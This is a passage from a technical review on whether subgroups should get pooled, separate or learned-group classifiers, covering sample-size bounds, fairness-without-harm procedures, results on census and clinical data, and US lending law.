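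Their theory covers a simplified network whose output is a linear function of its inputs. Adding parameters to such a network does not let it represent an interval, so the result does not contradict the one from Wang and colleagues. They acknowledge that nonlinear networks may behave differently. A wider gap also does not mean that separate models are more accurate, since a shared model can improve predictions for both groups but help one more than the other. They checked the theory on synthetic data and colored images of handwritten digits, not on demographic groups.

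More recently, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) argued for separate classifiers in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. One of their datasets contains bird photos in which 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A model that relies on the background does well on typical photos and badly on the others.

The worked example has two signals, the bird with strength 1 and the background with strength 2. A classifier specialized in typical photos uses both signals and is wrong 1.3% of the time. One specialized in atypical photos reverses the weight on the background and is equally accurate. A single classifier for both kinds does best by ignoring the background, but it is then wrong 15.9% of the time.

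This is another case where the groups need opposite rules, but the full gain requires knowing which kind of photo the classifier has received. The system that Garg and colleagues built works without that information. It passes each photo through several output heads on a shared network and picks the highest score, so the system as a whole is a group-blind classifier. In the worked case, no group-blind classifier, however complex, can get the worst group's error below 15.9%. Across equal numbers of typical and atypical photos, both classes have the same mix of backgrounds, so only the weaker bird signal distinguishes them.

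The paper acknowledges that one ideal classifier could serve both groups by relying on the bird itself, but it argues for separate heads because ordinary training tends to rely on the background instead. The system's worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on the birds and 86.1% on hair color in celebrity photos, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for ordinary training. A single model trained to minimize the worst group's loss reached 90.7% and 89.3%, but it had group labels and the new system did not. The groups in the celebrity photos combine gender with hair color, the outcome being predicted, so they involve only one demographic attribute.

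### The finite-sample theorem

Wang and colleagues also prove limits on the benefit when the developer has only the training records. Four quantities appear in their Theorem 4. Disagreement is now the share of records that the two trained separate models classify differently. The distance between the groups' features and the average training error of the separate models also come from the records themselves. The fourth quantity is a complexity term, Ω (omega), which accounts for overfitting. With probability at least 1 − δ:

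- benefit ≤ smaller disagreement + Ω
- benefit ≥ half the larger disagreement − distance − 3 × training error − Ω

There are two disagreement figures because each group's records give one. The complexity term is:

Ω = 4 × √[ (2*D* log(6*n*) + 2 log(8/δ)) / *n* ]

Here *n* is the size of the smaller group and *D* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with 10 features and a constant term has a VC dimension of 11. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Ω is about √(*D*/*n*), so halving the smaller group raises Ω by about 40%.

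For a linear classifier with 10 features, 100 people in the smaller group and 95% confidence, the calculation is:

1. 2 × 11 × log(600) is about 140.7, and 2 × log(160) is about 10.2.
2. Their sum, divided by 100, is about 1.51.
3. The square root is about 1.23, and multiplying by 4 gives about 4.9.

The loss cannot exceed 1, so the benefit always lies between −1 and 1, and an allowance of 4.9 in either direction does not narrow that range. The allowance falls to 1 at about 3,700 people and to 0.1 at about 544,000. At 8,000 people, the smallest group size in the OpenML experiment, it is still 0.70.

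Half the disagreement is at most one half, so the lower limit can guarantee a gain from splitting only if Ω is below one half. For this classifier, the smaller group would need about 17,000 people, even assuming total disagreement, identical features and no training error. If the features include precise measurements, hardly any two people have the same values, so the distance between the two sets of records is close to 1 and the lower limit guarantees no gain.

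The upper limit on the benefit of splitting is never below zero, so it cannot show that splitting would do harm, which is the main worry for a small subgroup. The exact conditions under which the benefit is positive or negative remain an open question. The theorem identifies the quantities that matter but gives no minimum group size.

### Later results on limited data

In *To Pool or Not To Pool*, Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024) point out that these bounds are worst-case, since they must hold for every possible population, and derive tighter ones for a shared model. Requiring a shared model to predict well for the large groups narrows the set of possible models, which leaves less room to fit chance patterns in the small group's data. In an example with three groups of 6,500, 3,000 and 500 people, this restriction reduced a measure of the capacity to overfit from 0.183 to 0.135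 for the smallest group, but only from 0.047 to 0.046 for the largest.

They then simulated three groups with 75%, 20% and 5% of the data and 15 features. The features affected the outcome in the same direction in every group but with different strengths. Pooled models almost always predicted better than separate ones for the two smaller groups. For the smallest, separate models did better only at the largest sample size, when the group had about 1,638 members. That figure is specific to the simulation, where pooling had an advantage because the features had similar effects in every group.

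Limited data can also harm the shared model. Fallah and colleagues studied a single linear model for two groups, with a chosen weight on each group's error. They found that estimation errors can raise one group's error while lowering the other's. Part of the harm grows with the difference between the groups' true coefficients, because the developer must also estimate how the features vary within each group, and mistakes there move the model away from the intended compromise. Knowing this variation in advance, as a lender might from a large pool of applicants, removes that part of the harm.

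In *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) assumed that one classifier is best for every group and asked how much data a developer needs to guarantee near-best accuracy for each group. The benefit-of-splitting is zero in this setting, so sharing data looks like the obvious choice.

If outcomes follow the best classifier exactly, sharing does save a great deal of data. If outcomes depart from it at a fixed rate, such as 25% of the time, the total number of records needed is at least of the order of:

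*D*/ε + *k* × min(1/ε², *D*/ε)

Here *k* is the number of groups and ε is the permitted excess error. Learning each group separately takes about *kD*/ε records. With 10 groups, a permitted excess error of 0.05 and a VC dimension of 11, the formulas give 2,420 records for shared learning and 2,200 for separate learning, so sharing saves nothing. With a VC dimension of 1,000, they give 24,000 for shared learning and 200,000 for separate learning. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so only the comparison is meaningful.

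Even a shared model needs enough data from each group to check its accuracy there. Telling an error rate of 25% from one of 30% takes about 1/ε² records from every group, or 400 when the difference ε is 0.05. The 40 subgroups of gender, race and age counted earlier would together need 16,000 records, spread evenly, and the smallest subgroups in a real dataset fall far short of 400 each.

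## Separating only the groups that gain from it: attribute trees and learned groupings

The smallest subgroups in real datasets have too few records to check a shared model, let alone to train separate ones. A developer can still give separate models to the subgroups that would gain from them and merge the others into larger groups. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) proposed a procedure for doing this with several sensitive attributes at once in *Fairness without Harm*. They had medicine in mind, where they argue that a model may use attributes such as gender and ethnicity if this is in every group's interest.

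### Rationality and envy-freeness

The proposal starts from a group-blind pooled model and allows separate models only if two conditions hold for every group:

- Rationality: the group's error rate is no higher with its own model than with the pooled model.
- Envy-freeness: the group's error rate is no higher with its own model than with any other group's model.

If people want accurate predictions, a group then has no collective reason to hide its attributes and get the pooled model, or to misreport them and get another group's model. Ustun and colleagues describe this as what the majority of a group would choose, though the majority is only of the people for whom the two models give different predictions. If a women's model and the pooled model disagree about 20 women, and the women's model is right about 12 of them, then 12 women gain from the separate model and 8 lose.

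These conditions do not require equal accuracy across groups. In one of the paper's examples, the features predict opposite outcomes in two groups, and separate models misclassify 33% of each group. Forcing a pooled model to be equally accurate for both groups raises the error rate to 50% in each.

### The splitting procedure

The procedure builds a tree of groups and then tests it:

1. Train a pooled model on everyone.
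2. For each current group, consider every attribute that has not yet split it, and train trial models for the smaller groups that the split would create. Skip splits that leave a group with too few records.
3. Score each possible split by a bound on the chance that some subgroup would do better with a model other than its own. Keep the split with the lowest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no split is possible, and save the tree at every stage.
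5. Check each saved tree on held-out records. Discard it if any subgroup does significantly worse with its assigned model than with the pooled model or another group's model.
6. Of the remaining trees, choose the one with the lowest cost, such as the error rate of the worst-off subgroup.

In step 3, each comparison between two models adds 4 × exp(−*n* × gap² / 2) to the score, where *n* is the number of people in the subgroup and the gap is the lead of the subgroup's own model in training accuracy. A 10-point lead adds 0.027 for a subgroup of 1,000 people and 2.4 for a subgroup of 100. The score is not adjusted for overfitting, so a model that has memorized a small subgroup's records has a large training lead and can score well. Step 5 therefore provides most of the protection for small subgroups.

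A small tree shows how splitting can stop early. Suppose the attributes are sex and age, with a dividing line at 60. Sex gives the best first split, and dividing men by age gives the next best. The saved trees are:

| Tree | Groups with their own model |
|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone together |
| 2 | Men; women |
| 3 | Men under 60; men over 60; women |
| 4 | Men under 60; men over 60; women under 60; women over 60 |

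In tree 4, each subgroup's model is compared with the pooled model and with the other three groups' models, which makes 16 tests. Ustun and colleagues divide a permitted false-alarm rate of 10% among all the tests, so each one has to reach significance at about 0.6%. McNemar's test, which they use, counts only the people about whom one model is right and the other wrong. Suppose there are 15 such women over 60, and the pooled model is right about 13 of them. Two equally accurate models would produce a result that lopsided about 0.4% of the time, so the procedure discards tree 4. If tree 3 passes its own tests and has the lowest cost, the procedure stops at "women", and women over 60 share a model with younger women.

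The test misses harm when a subgroup is very small. If the two models differed on only seven women over 60 and the pooled model were right about all seven, the probability would be 0.8%, and tree 4 would remain. Ustun and colleagues call their approach optimistic because it keeps a split unless there is evidence against it. They also mention a reversed test, which would split only when there is evidence for splitting and so would nearly always pool a small subgroup.

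### How much data the guarantee needs

Ustun and colleagues also prove a condition under which separate models satisfy both requirements on new people. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough for every group to have at least

*n* ≥ [64 ln|*H*| + 4 ln(2*G*²/δ)] / gap²

members. Here |*H*| is the number of models in the family, *G* is the number of groups, and the gap is the group's smallest lead in training accuracy over the pooled model and every other group's model.

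For the family of 550 models from the earlier calculations, with 12 groups and 95% confidence, a group whose own model leads by 10 points needs about 44,000 members, and a group with a 30-point lead needs about 4,900. With four groups, the figure for a 10-point lead falls only to about 43,000, so the requirement per group barely depends on the number of groups. The total data required still rises with the number of groups, because every group has to meet the requirement. This condition is sufficient, so it does not rule out success with less data, but it gives no assurance for subgroups of realistic size.

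The theorem also explains why Ustun and colleagues made the unusual choice of training with integer programming, an exact search method that finds the linear model with the fewest training errors. Logistic regression minimizes a smooth substitute for the error rate, so a group's own model can make more training errors than the pooled one. With integer programming, a group's own model cannot make more errors on that group's training data than any other linear model.

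### Results on five datasets

The 2019 experiments used five datasets, each with between four and 12 subgroups formed by combining several attributes. In the Adult census data, for example, the 12 subgroups combined gender, immigration status and marital status. Two other datasets covered rearrest among criminal defendants, one of them for violent crime only. Of the remaining two, one covered the diagnosis of sleep apnea and one the diagnosis of lung cancer. The experiments used half of the records to grow the tree, a quarter to prune it and a quarter for the final test.

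The table compares three approaches. A violation is a statistically significant failure of rationality or envy-freeness for a subgroup in the test data.

| Dataset | Records | Subgroups | Violations, separate logistic regressions for all subgroups | Tree with logistic regression: models / violations | Tree with error-minimizing models: models / violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 49,440 | 12 | 1 | 7 / 1 | 9 / 0 |
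| Sleep apnea | 3,016 | 6 | 0 | 4 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Rearrest | 7,168 | 6 | 3 | 4 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| Lung cancer | 62,916 | 4 | 1 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 0 |
| Violent rearrest | 10,960 | 6 | 0 | 2 / 2 | 6 / 0 |

The tree with error-minimizing models had no violations. The tree with logistic regression had five, as many as separate logistic regressions for every subgroup, so much of the improvement may come from the error-minimizing training rather than the tree. On the lung cancer and violent rearrest data, the best tree gave every subgroup its own model.

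Stopping early sometimes produced larger gains and sometimes smaller ones. On the sleep apnea data, two models raised accuracy for the subgroup that gained most by 30.8 points over the pooled model, compared with 13.7 points for six separate logistic regressions. On the rearrest data, the corresponding gains were 2.2 and 11.5 points.

The violent rearrest data usually have 4,743 records, so the larger figure here suggests that records were repeated to balance the outcomes within each subgroup. If this was done before the data were split into training and test sets, copies of the same person's record could appear in both, which would make models that overfit look better than they are.

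### Harm hidden inside a group

A model can meet a guarantee about the average member of a group and still harm some of its members. Suppose the pooled model is wrong about 90 of 300 younger women and 20 of 100 older women. A separate model for all women is wrong about 60 of the younger women and 30 of the older ones. The error rate for women falls from 27.5% to 22.5%, so women as a group would choose the new model, but the rate for older women rises from 20% to 30%.

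Ustun and colleagues therefore check both conditions for the smallest subgroups the recorded attributes define, even when those subgroups share a model. In the example, they would compare older women's errors under the women's model with their errors under the pooled model. When a dataset is too small for this, they allow checking only the groups that the tree created, which would miss the harm to older women. Neither version can detect harm to subgroups defined by an unrecorded attribute.

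Later work found such harm in standard clinical models. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained a coupled model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnea by adding indicators for sex and age group to a logistic regression. Overall training error fell from 20.4% for the group-blind model to 19.4%, but it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for the 123 women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for the 49 men under 30. The harm also appeared in test data.

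One cause is that separate markers for sex and age cannot represent a combination of the two. In an invented example, all 25 young men and all 25 older women have an illness, while none of the 24 young women and 27 older men do. A linear model that uses only the markers adds a score for sex to a score for age, so a young man and an older woman have the same combined score as a young woman and an older man. If the first two have positive scores, which predict illness, at least one of the other two must have one too. The most accurate model is wrong about all 24 young women, the smallest group, although a group-blind model that predicts no illness for anyone is right about all of them.

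Separate models avoid this problem, but each trains on less data. Suriyakumar and colleagues compared them with a group-blind model on six clinical datasets, forming subgroups by age and sex or, in one case, by age and HIV status. The changes below are in percentage points of test error for logistic regression, and a positive number means that separate models made fewer errors.

| Task or data source | Patients | Subgroups | Overall gain | Best subgroup | Worst subgroup |
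|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 181 | 4 | 2.6 | 10.6 | −8.4 |
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | 6 | 7.0 | 21.7 | −7.8 |
| Cardiac, eICU data | 1,341 | 4 | −0.9 | 13.0 | −8.6 |
| Cardiac, MIMIC data | 5,289 | 4 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Mortality, HIV status and age | 7,797 | 4 | 0.4 | 3.5 | −23.3 |
| Mortality, age and sex | 25,366 | 6 | 3.2 | 20.8 | −0.6 |

Separate models reduced overall error on five of the six datasets, but in four of them some subgroup lost more than seven points. Harm to the worst-off subgroup was negligible in two of the three largest datasets. The third grouped patients by HIV status, and its HIV-positive subgroups were probably small. The heart disease figures are mostly noise, because the test set was a fifth of 181 patients, or about nine per subgroup. No design avoided harm across all the datasets and types of model, so the researchers recommend checking each subgroup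 instead of trusting any one design.

They then examined mortality among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, grouped by race and sex. The usual coupled model did worse than the group-blind one for Black men and for men in the "other" race category. Men in the "other" category would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race, which violates envy-freeness. For Black women, the coupled model was wrong 55.5% of the time, and a model trained only on Black women cut that by more than 30 points. The test set held about 413 patients across all six subgroups, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but the result shows that a separate model can greatly help a small subgroup. They propose giving each subgroup whichever of the group-blind, coupled and separate models predicts best for it. Other researchers have automated this choice for medical images.

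Suriyakumar and colleagues caution that the two conditions are "not an individual-level guarantee", because a subgroup's average can improve while some members do worse. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023) partly addresses this by letting each person decide what to report. Someone could report her sex but not her HIV status, or report nothing and receive predictions as accurate as those of a model without group attributes.

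Checking every subgroup has limits too. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* that no test can reliably confirm a gain for every group defined by 19 or more two-valued attributes, even with records on eight billion people. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to other kinds of prediction in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* and found real datasets in which some effects on subgroups could not be tested.

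### Learning the groups from the data

Sensitive attributes may also do a poor job of separating people whose outcomes follow different patterns. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, do not use them. Their method trains a group classifier, a small neural network that sorts people into a chosen number of groups by their other features, together with one logistic regression per group. Rationality and envy-freeness then apply to the learned groups.

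The two parts have to train together, because the records available to each model depend on how the classifier sorts people. The training goal combines two comparisons for every learned group:

(pooled model's error − own model's error) + average over all models of (that model's error − own model's error)

The algorithm maximizes a simplified version of this, averaged over the groups. The classifier gives each person a probability of belonging to each group, which makes the goal smooth enough to optimize gradually. At each step, the algorithm adjusts the classifier and then each logistic regression. At first, the classifier put most people in one group, so the researchers added a penalty for unequal group sizes.

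With two groups, the simplified goal subtracts three points when a person's assigned model makes a mistake about them and adds one when the other model does. The score can therefore rise because the other model got worse, which improves measured envy-freeness but does nothing for the people in the group.

Cai and colleagues give a sample-complexity argument for the method. If the smallest learned group has *n* members and there are *K* groups, the value of the goal in the data is within ε of its true value with probability at least

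1 − 2*K*(*K* + 1) × exp(−2ε²*n*/9)

For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, two groups need about 2,470 members each, or about 4,900 people in total, while twelve groups need about 3,930 each, or 47,000 in total. Fewer groups therefore make the estimate much more reliable. The proof treats the models as fixed and has no term for the size of the model family, so it shows how precisely a developer can score finished models on new records, but not how much the models overfit their training data.

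A further theorem limits the advantage of grouping by a sensitive attribute over the learned grouping to three times a measure of how much the two sets of groups differ. If the other features reveal the sensitive attribute exactly and the classifier can learn the connection, that difference can be zero, in which case the learned grouping is at least as good.

The condition matters because a system that sorts people by their features alone is still group-blind, so the loss that Wang and colleagues calculated for groups with the same features but different rules remains. The paper's synthetic test avoids this difficulty because its two features reveal each of the two hidden attributes about 99% of the time. In that test, the learned grouping beat a split on either attribute alone.

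### Results for the learned groups

On the Adult data, two learned groups gave an overall accuracy of 83.4%, compared with 81.3% for a pooled model and 80.7% for separate models by race. On a German credit dataset with only 1,000 records, accuracy was 74.2% for learned groups, 70.7% for a pooled model and 65.9% for separate models by sex. On the violent rearrest data and a bank marketing dataset, pooling was also less accurate than learned groups but more accurate than splitting by one sensitive attribute.

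Cai and colleagues also compared their method with training a separate model for every combination of attributes. Their method used two models on each of the Adult, rearrest and violent rearrest datasets, while full separation used 12, six and six. The learned groups had no violations, while full separation had one on Adult, three on rearrest and none on violent rearrest. Full separation gave a larger gain to the subgroup that benefited most in each dataset, for example 17.6 points against 11.1 on Adult.

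The comparison favors the learned groups in several ways. Two groups give four conditions to check and 12 give 144, so full separation has many more chances to fail. The results for the learned groups come from the run that was most accurate on the test data. Most of the figures for the older methods match those in the 2019 paper, which prepared the data differently. The comparison also leaves out the tree with error-minimizing models, which had no violations on the same three datasets.

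On the rearrest data, the learned groups partly followed race, sex and age. Non-white men under 45 were much more common in one group, and non-white women aged 25 to 45 in the other. To test whether this pattern explained the results, Cai and colleagues put those two subgroups in different groups and divided everyone else at random. Accuracy with this split was 62.5%, compared with 62.0% for a split by race and 64.7% for the learned groups. The half-point gain over the race split is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that combining attributes helped.

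The main objection to learned groups is that they need not match any protected group. Black women, for example, may be spread across two learned groups, so having no violations in either group does not show that Black women are better off than with a pooled model. Cai and colleagues reply that sensitive attributes alone do not capture how people differ, and that training a model for every combination of attributes would overfit. Both points support using learned groups to build models, but a developer who has the sensitive attributes can still use them afterwards to check the results for each subgroup.

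### Where US law allows models that differ by group

The law may prohibit a split even if it improves accuracy. In US lending, *Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, generally bars lenders from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. It also requires them to evaluate married and unmarried applicants by the same standards. A lender therefore could not use the tree for the Adult data, which splits people by gender and marital status. The rules do allow lenders to consider immigration status.

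Age is an exception. A statistically sound scoring system may use it, provided that the system does not disadvantage applicants aged 62 or over because of their age. The official commentary also discusses separate models for different ages, which it calls age-split scorecards. If a lender has one scorecard for applicants under 30 and another for everyone else, the system does not count as scoring age. If the lender puts older applicants in a narrower age band, the system does count as scoring age, and the lender must ensure that it does not treat their age as a negative factor.

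Learned groups do not use sensitive attributes, but they can still track them, as the rearrest data showed. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a 2026 amendment to Regulation B, in force since July 21, removed the "effects test", which concerned unequal results without intent to discriminate. The rules now cover a neutral-looking criterion only if it acts as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to favor or disadvantage people on that basis. They would probably not cover a grouping that a lender learned purely to improve accuracy.

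The U.S. Code (2011) forbids changing applicants' results on job tests, or using different pass marks, because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring model that scored the same test answers differently for men and women would appear to break that rule. Clinical models are less restricted, and many already include race or sex. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend using race in them only when there is evidence that it improves predictions.

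## Predicting for Black women with US Census data

Even where the law allows a model to use race and sex, a developer needs to know whether other groups' records help to predict outcomes for a small subgroup. In 2022, Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the splitting analysis, tested this for Black women. They used California records from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey and divided people by race and sex into four subgroups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Black women were the smallest subgroup.

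The models had three prediction tasks:

- **Income:** whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.
- **Public coverage:** whether someone aged 65 or under who earns less than $30,000 a year has public health insurance.
- **Travel time:** whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes, the US median in 2018 according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*.

The model was a small neural network with 30 units in each hidden layer. Wang and colleagues evaluated it by AUC, the chance that it gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. AUC is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect model. It depends only on how a model ranks people, so it doesn't measure whether the predictions for a whole group are too high or too low. The researchers consider these errors easier to fix, because a developer can correct them afterwards with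 one or two numbers per group.

### Training on one group at a time

In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues trained each model on the same number of records from a single subgroup and tested it on Black women. The table gives the AUC in percent.

| Task | Trained on Black women | Trained on white women | Trained on Black men | Trained on white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 | 75 ± 1 | 76 ± 1 |
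| Public coverage | 74 ± 1 | 71 ± 1 | 73 ± 2 | 72 ± 2 |
| Travel time | 67 ± 2 | 63 ± 2 | 64 ± 2 | 59 ± 1 |

Every model in the table is tested on the same people, and only the training data change, so the scores are easier to interpret than comparisons between groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will usually perform better for some groups than for others, because the groups' data differ. A lower score for Black women than for white men could therefore mean only that Black women's outcomes are harder to predict.

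The choice of training group made little difference when predicting income. For the other two tasks, training on Black women's records gave the best score. Wang and colleagues call this a subgroup difference, meaning that a model learns less about Black women from another subgroup's records than from the same number of Black women's own records.

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals from five trials, each with a different random split of the data. If the trials were independent, the margin on the difference between two scores would be the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For travel time, using Black women's data gave a score 8 points higher than using white men's, with a margin of about 2.2, and 4 points higher than using white women's, with a margin of 2.8. The score was 3 points higher than with Black men's data, also with a margin of 2.8, so the interval for that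 difference barely excludes zero.

For public coverage, only the 3-point lead over white women's data is clear. The leads over white men's data (2 points) and Black men's data (1 point) are within a margin of 2.2. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the table rounds scores to whole points and all five trials drew on the same pool of respondents.

The income result gives no reason to train a separate model for Black women, because doing so would discard everyone else's records without any benefit. For travel time, white men's records were poor training data for predictions about Black women, so a shared model trained mostly on those records may rank Black women badly. Neither experiment trained a pooled model on everyone, so the results show which records are useful but not which design predicts best.

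### What equal sample sizes leave out

Using the same number of records from each subgroup separates the relevance of the data from its amount, but a real developer has far fewer records on Black women than on white men. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) counts 195,665 people in the California income data, of whom about 4.2% are Black and 42.5% are white. If half of each group are women, there are about 4,100 Black women and 42,000 white men. Wang and colleagues used 49% of their records for training, which would leave about 2,000 Black women and 20,000 white men. They do not report how many records they used from each subgroup, but the number could not have been much above 2,000 for income.

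An invented example shows how scarcity can reverse the ranking in the table. Suppose that training on Black women approaches an AUC of 70% as the data grow, while training on white women approaches only 66%. Suppose also that each model falls short of its limit by 150/√*n* points, where *n* is the number of training records. With 2,000 records each, the scores are 66.6% and 62.6%, close to the real results for travel time. If the developer has 20,000 records on white women, the comparison becomes:

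| Records on Black women | AUC, trained on Black women | AUC, trained on 20,000 white women |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.0 | 64.9 |
| 200 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| 880 | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| 2,000 | 66.6 | 64.9 |

In this example, a model trained only on Black women is better than the other model once it has more than about 880 of their records. With fewer, the model trained on less relevant records is better because it has so much more data. A real developer could also combine the two sources, as in the decoupling study.

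Four subgroups is also a very coarse division. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) used data from the same 2018 survey, with 3 to 14 protected attributes per dataset. Combining these attributes gives from about 1,200 to more than 5 billion possible subgroups, while the samples contain roughly 10,000 to 380,000 people. Dividing Black women further by age and disability would soon bring the groups below 880.

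### Mixing Black men and white women

Black men and white women each share one attribute with Black women. In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues looked for the best a model could do with records on those two subgroups alone:

1. Train on Black men and white women in different proportions, with no Black women.
2. Choose the proportion that gives the highest AUC on a validation set of Black women.
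3. Replace some of the mix with records on Black women, keep the total the same, and see whether the AUC for Black women rises.

If it rises clearly, Black women's outcomes have some pattern that the model could not learn from the mix. Wang and colleagues call this an intersectional difference. Subgroups can also differ without it. For example, Black men's data and white women's data may each lack a different part of the pattern, so the model needs both sets but no others.

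The researchers ran the experiment on the two tasks with a subgroup difference. Adding Black women's records barely raised the AUC for public coverage, but did raise it for travel time. They say the increase for travel time may reflect a pattern particular to Black women, though they describe the results as somewhat noisy.

| Task | Subgroup difference | Intersectional difference | What it implies for a small subgroup |
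|---|---|---|---|
| Income | No | Not tested | Other groups' data can stand in for its own |
| Public coverage | Yes | Probably not | A shared model can learn from Black men and white women |
| Travel time | Yes | Probably | Borrowed data fall short, so the subgroup needs records of its own |

For public coverage, Wang and colleagues conclude that a model should use the structure of the attributes. Many algorithms treat each combination of attributes as an unrelated label, so the model does not account for what "Black woman" and "Black man" have in common. Separate models for each combination have the same drawback.

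The travel time result has another possible explanation. In the mix, every Black person is a man and every white person is a woman, so a model trained on it cannot separate the effects of race and gender. Suppose the right weight on some feature is 1 for white men, 2 for white women, 3 for Black men and 4 for Black women. Being a woman adds 1 and being Black adds 2, so the pattern includes no effect unique to Black women.

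A linear model that ignores race and gender would learn a weight between 2 and 3 for the mix. A model that uses them could fit both groups perfectly, but the records would not determine its weight for Black women. Adding white men would determine that weight as 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. Wang and colleagues left white men out of the mix, so their experiment cannot distinguish a pattern unique to Black women from the sum of a race pattern and a gender pattern.

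Choosing the proportion also takes validation records that a small subgroup lacks.

### How finely to divide the training groups

If borrowing works for some groups and not others, a developer also has to decide which groups the model should distinguish. Wang and colleagues studied this choice using data on people whom US statistics have often combined as "Asian Pacific Islander", including Hmong, Japanese, Cambodian and Indian Americans. Their test concerns race alone, not combinations of attributes.

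They trained a plain neural network and five fairness algorithms on the income and travel time data, using the same records with three versions of the group labels. The first version put all Asians and Pacific Islanders in one group, the second separated Asians from Pacific Islanders, and the third used more than ten finer groups, each with at least 300 people, including at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases.

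Wang and colleagues judged every version on the finer groups, measuring the largest gap between any two groups in the average score a model gave to people who had the outcome. The finest labels did not always produce the smallest gap, even though they matched the test groups exactly. On travel time, the smallest gap, 0.03 ± 0.01, came from an algorithm by Kearns and colleagues that used only two groups.

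The researchers suggest that models may overfit small groups, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from sharing a label. The gap measures even treatment, though, and a model that gave everyone the same score would have a gap of zero. They tuned their models to balance the gap against accuracy, but they report only the gap when comparing labels. At the minimum group size, the test set would also contain only about nine positive cases.

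A second test covered people who chose "Other" as their race. In the 2000 census, 97% of them also reported Hispanic origin, so they have more in common than the label suggests. Wang and colleagues tried keeping "Other" as a group, assigning each person to the racial group of the most similar person in the data, and leaving these people out of training. Keeping the group often worked best for predicting employment, but reassigning people worked better for predicting income with two of the algorithms.

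They advise choosing training groups based on both knowledge of the context and experiments. If a small group resembles a larger one, merging the two may help. Finer groups are safer for methods that adjust a finished model, because these methods usually learn only one or two numbers per group, so they are less likely to overfit.

They recommend dividing people as finely as possible for testing, regardless of the groups used in training. Developers can show uncertainty with error bars and also report results for larger groups. If a dataset lacks attributes that matter in its setting, developers should consider collecting more, with privacy in mind.

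*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) also found that the best groups to use in training can differ from the groups used in testing. The researchers built a bias into three image datasets and one text dataset. In the chest X-rays, for example, pacemakers usually appeared with the same diagnosis in training but not in testing, and the link was stronger for one sex. Models that learned this shortcut could be less accurate for one sex than for the other.

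Rebalancing the training data by sex, or by the matching attribute in the other datasets, left the worse-off group's accuracy at 69.4% on average, slightly below the 70.5% of a model with no correction. Rebalancing by the shortcut and the outcome raised it to 77.9%, and rebalancing by all three raised it to 79.2%.

Alloula and colleagues found no significant effect from splitting groups more finely, which seems to conflict with the 2022 results. But their finest division had only eight groups, and they note that the methods they tested are designed to stay stable with many subgroups, so the result is weak evidence about dozens of groups with a few people in each. They still recommend evaluating models on the groups that matter, even if training uses different ones.

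### Later evidence from census, income and hospital data

Pfohl and colleagues repeated part of the comparison between tasks with more data. They used California records from several years up to 2018, including about 41,000 Black people for each task, and divided people into six groups by race and ethnicity. Including a person's group as a model input improved predictions of public coverage for nearly every group but improved income predictions only slightly. This agrees with the 2022 finding that the training group mattered for coverage but not for income, although Pfohl and colleagues grouped people by a single attribute.

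They also found evidence in favor of separate models. In the income task, the smallest group had 8,910 people and combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Among people with the same predicted probability from the group-blind model, the actual rate of high income differed between this group and others. Adding group membership as a feature did not solve this problem, but training separate models reduced it. The researchers suggest that the coupled model may have served this group poorly because the group was such a small share of the data. Most intersectional subgroups, however, have far fewer than 8,910 people.

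*Intersectional Divergence* (Germino, Moniz and Chawla, 2025) examined predictions of income in dollars for four subgroups defined by race and sex. The data covered 2,341 people from a long-running US survey, with between 453 and 722 in each subgroup. The average error was 26.8% larger for people who were neither Black nor Hispanic than for Black and Hispanic people. This gap was 48.6% among men. Among women, it was 3.3% in the opposite direction, with larger errors for Black and Hispanic women.

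Racial gaps among women and men can also cancel out when the two groups are combined. In a dataset of criminal defendants, the racial gap in error was 1.0% overall, but 13.9% among women and 1.4% in the opposite direction among men.

Germino and colleagues also trained a separate model for each subgroup and compared it with a pooled one over 20 random splits. On the income data, the mean squared error was 1.35 billion for separate models and 1.27 billion for the pooled model, or typical errors of about $36,700 and $35,600. The difference is small compared with the variation between splits. The pooled model also ranked better on average across their four datasets, one of which had only a single sensitive attribute. Its average rank for squared error was 1.6 among 13 methods, compared with 2.6 for separate models. The ranks use error over everyone, so they do not show whether separate models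 hurt the smallest subgroups more than the others.

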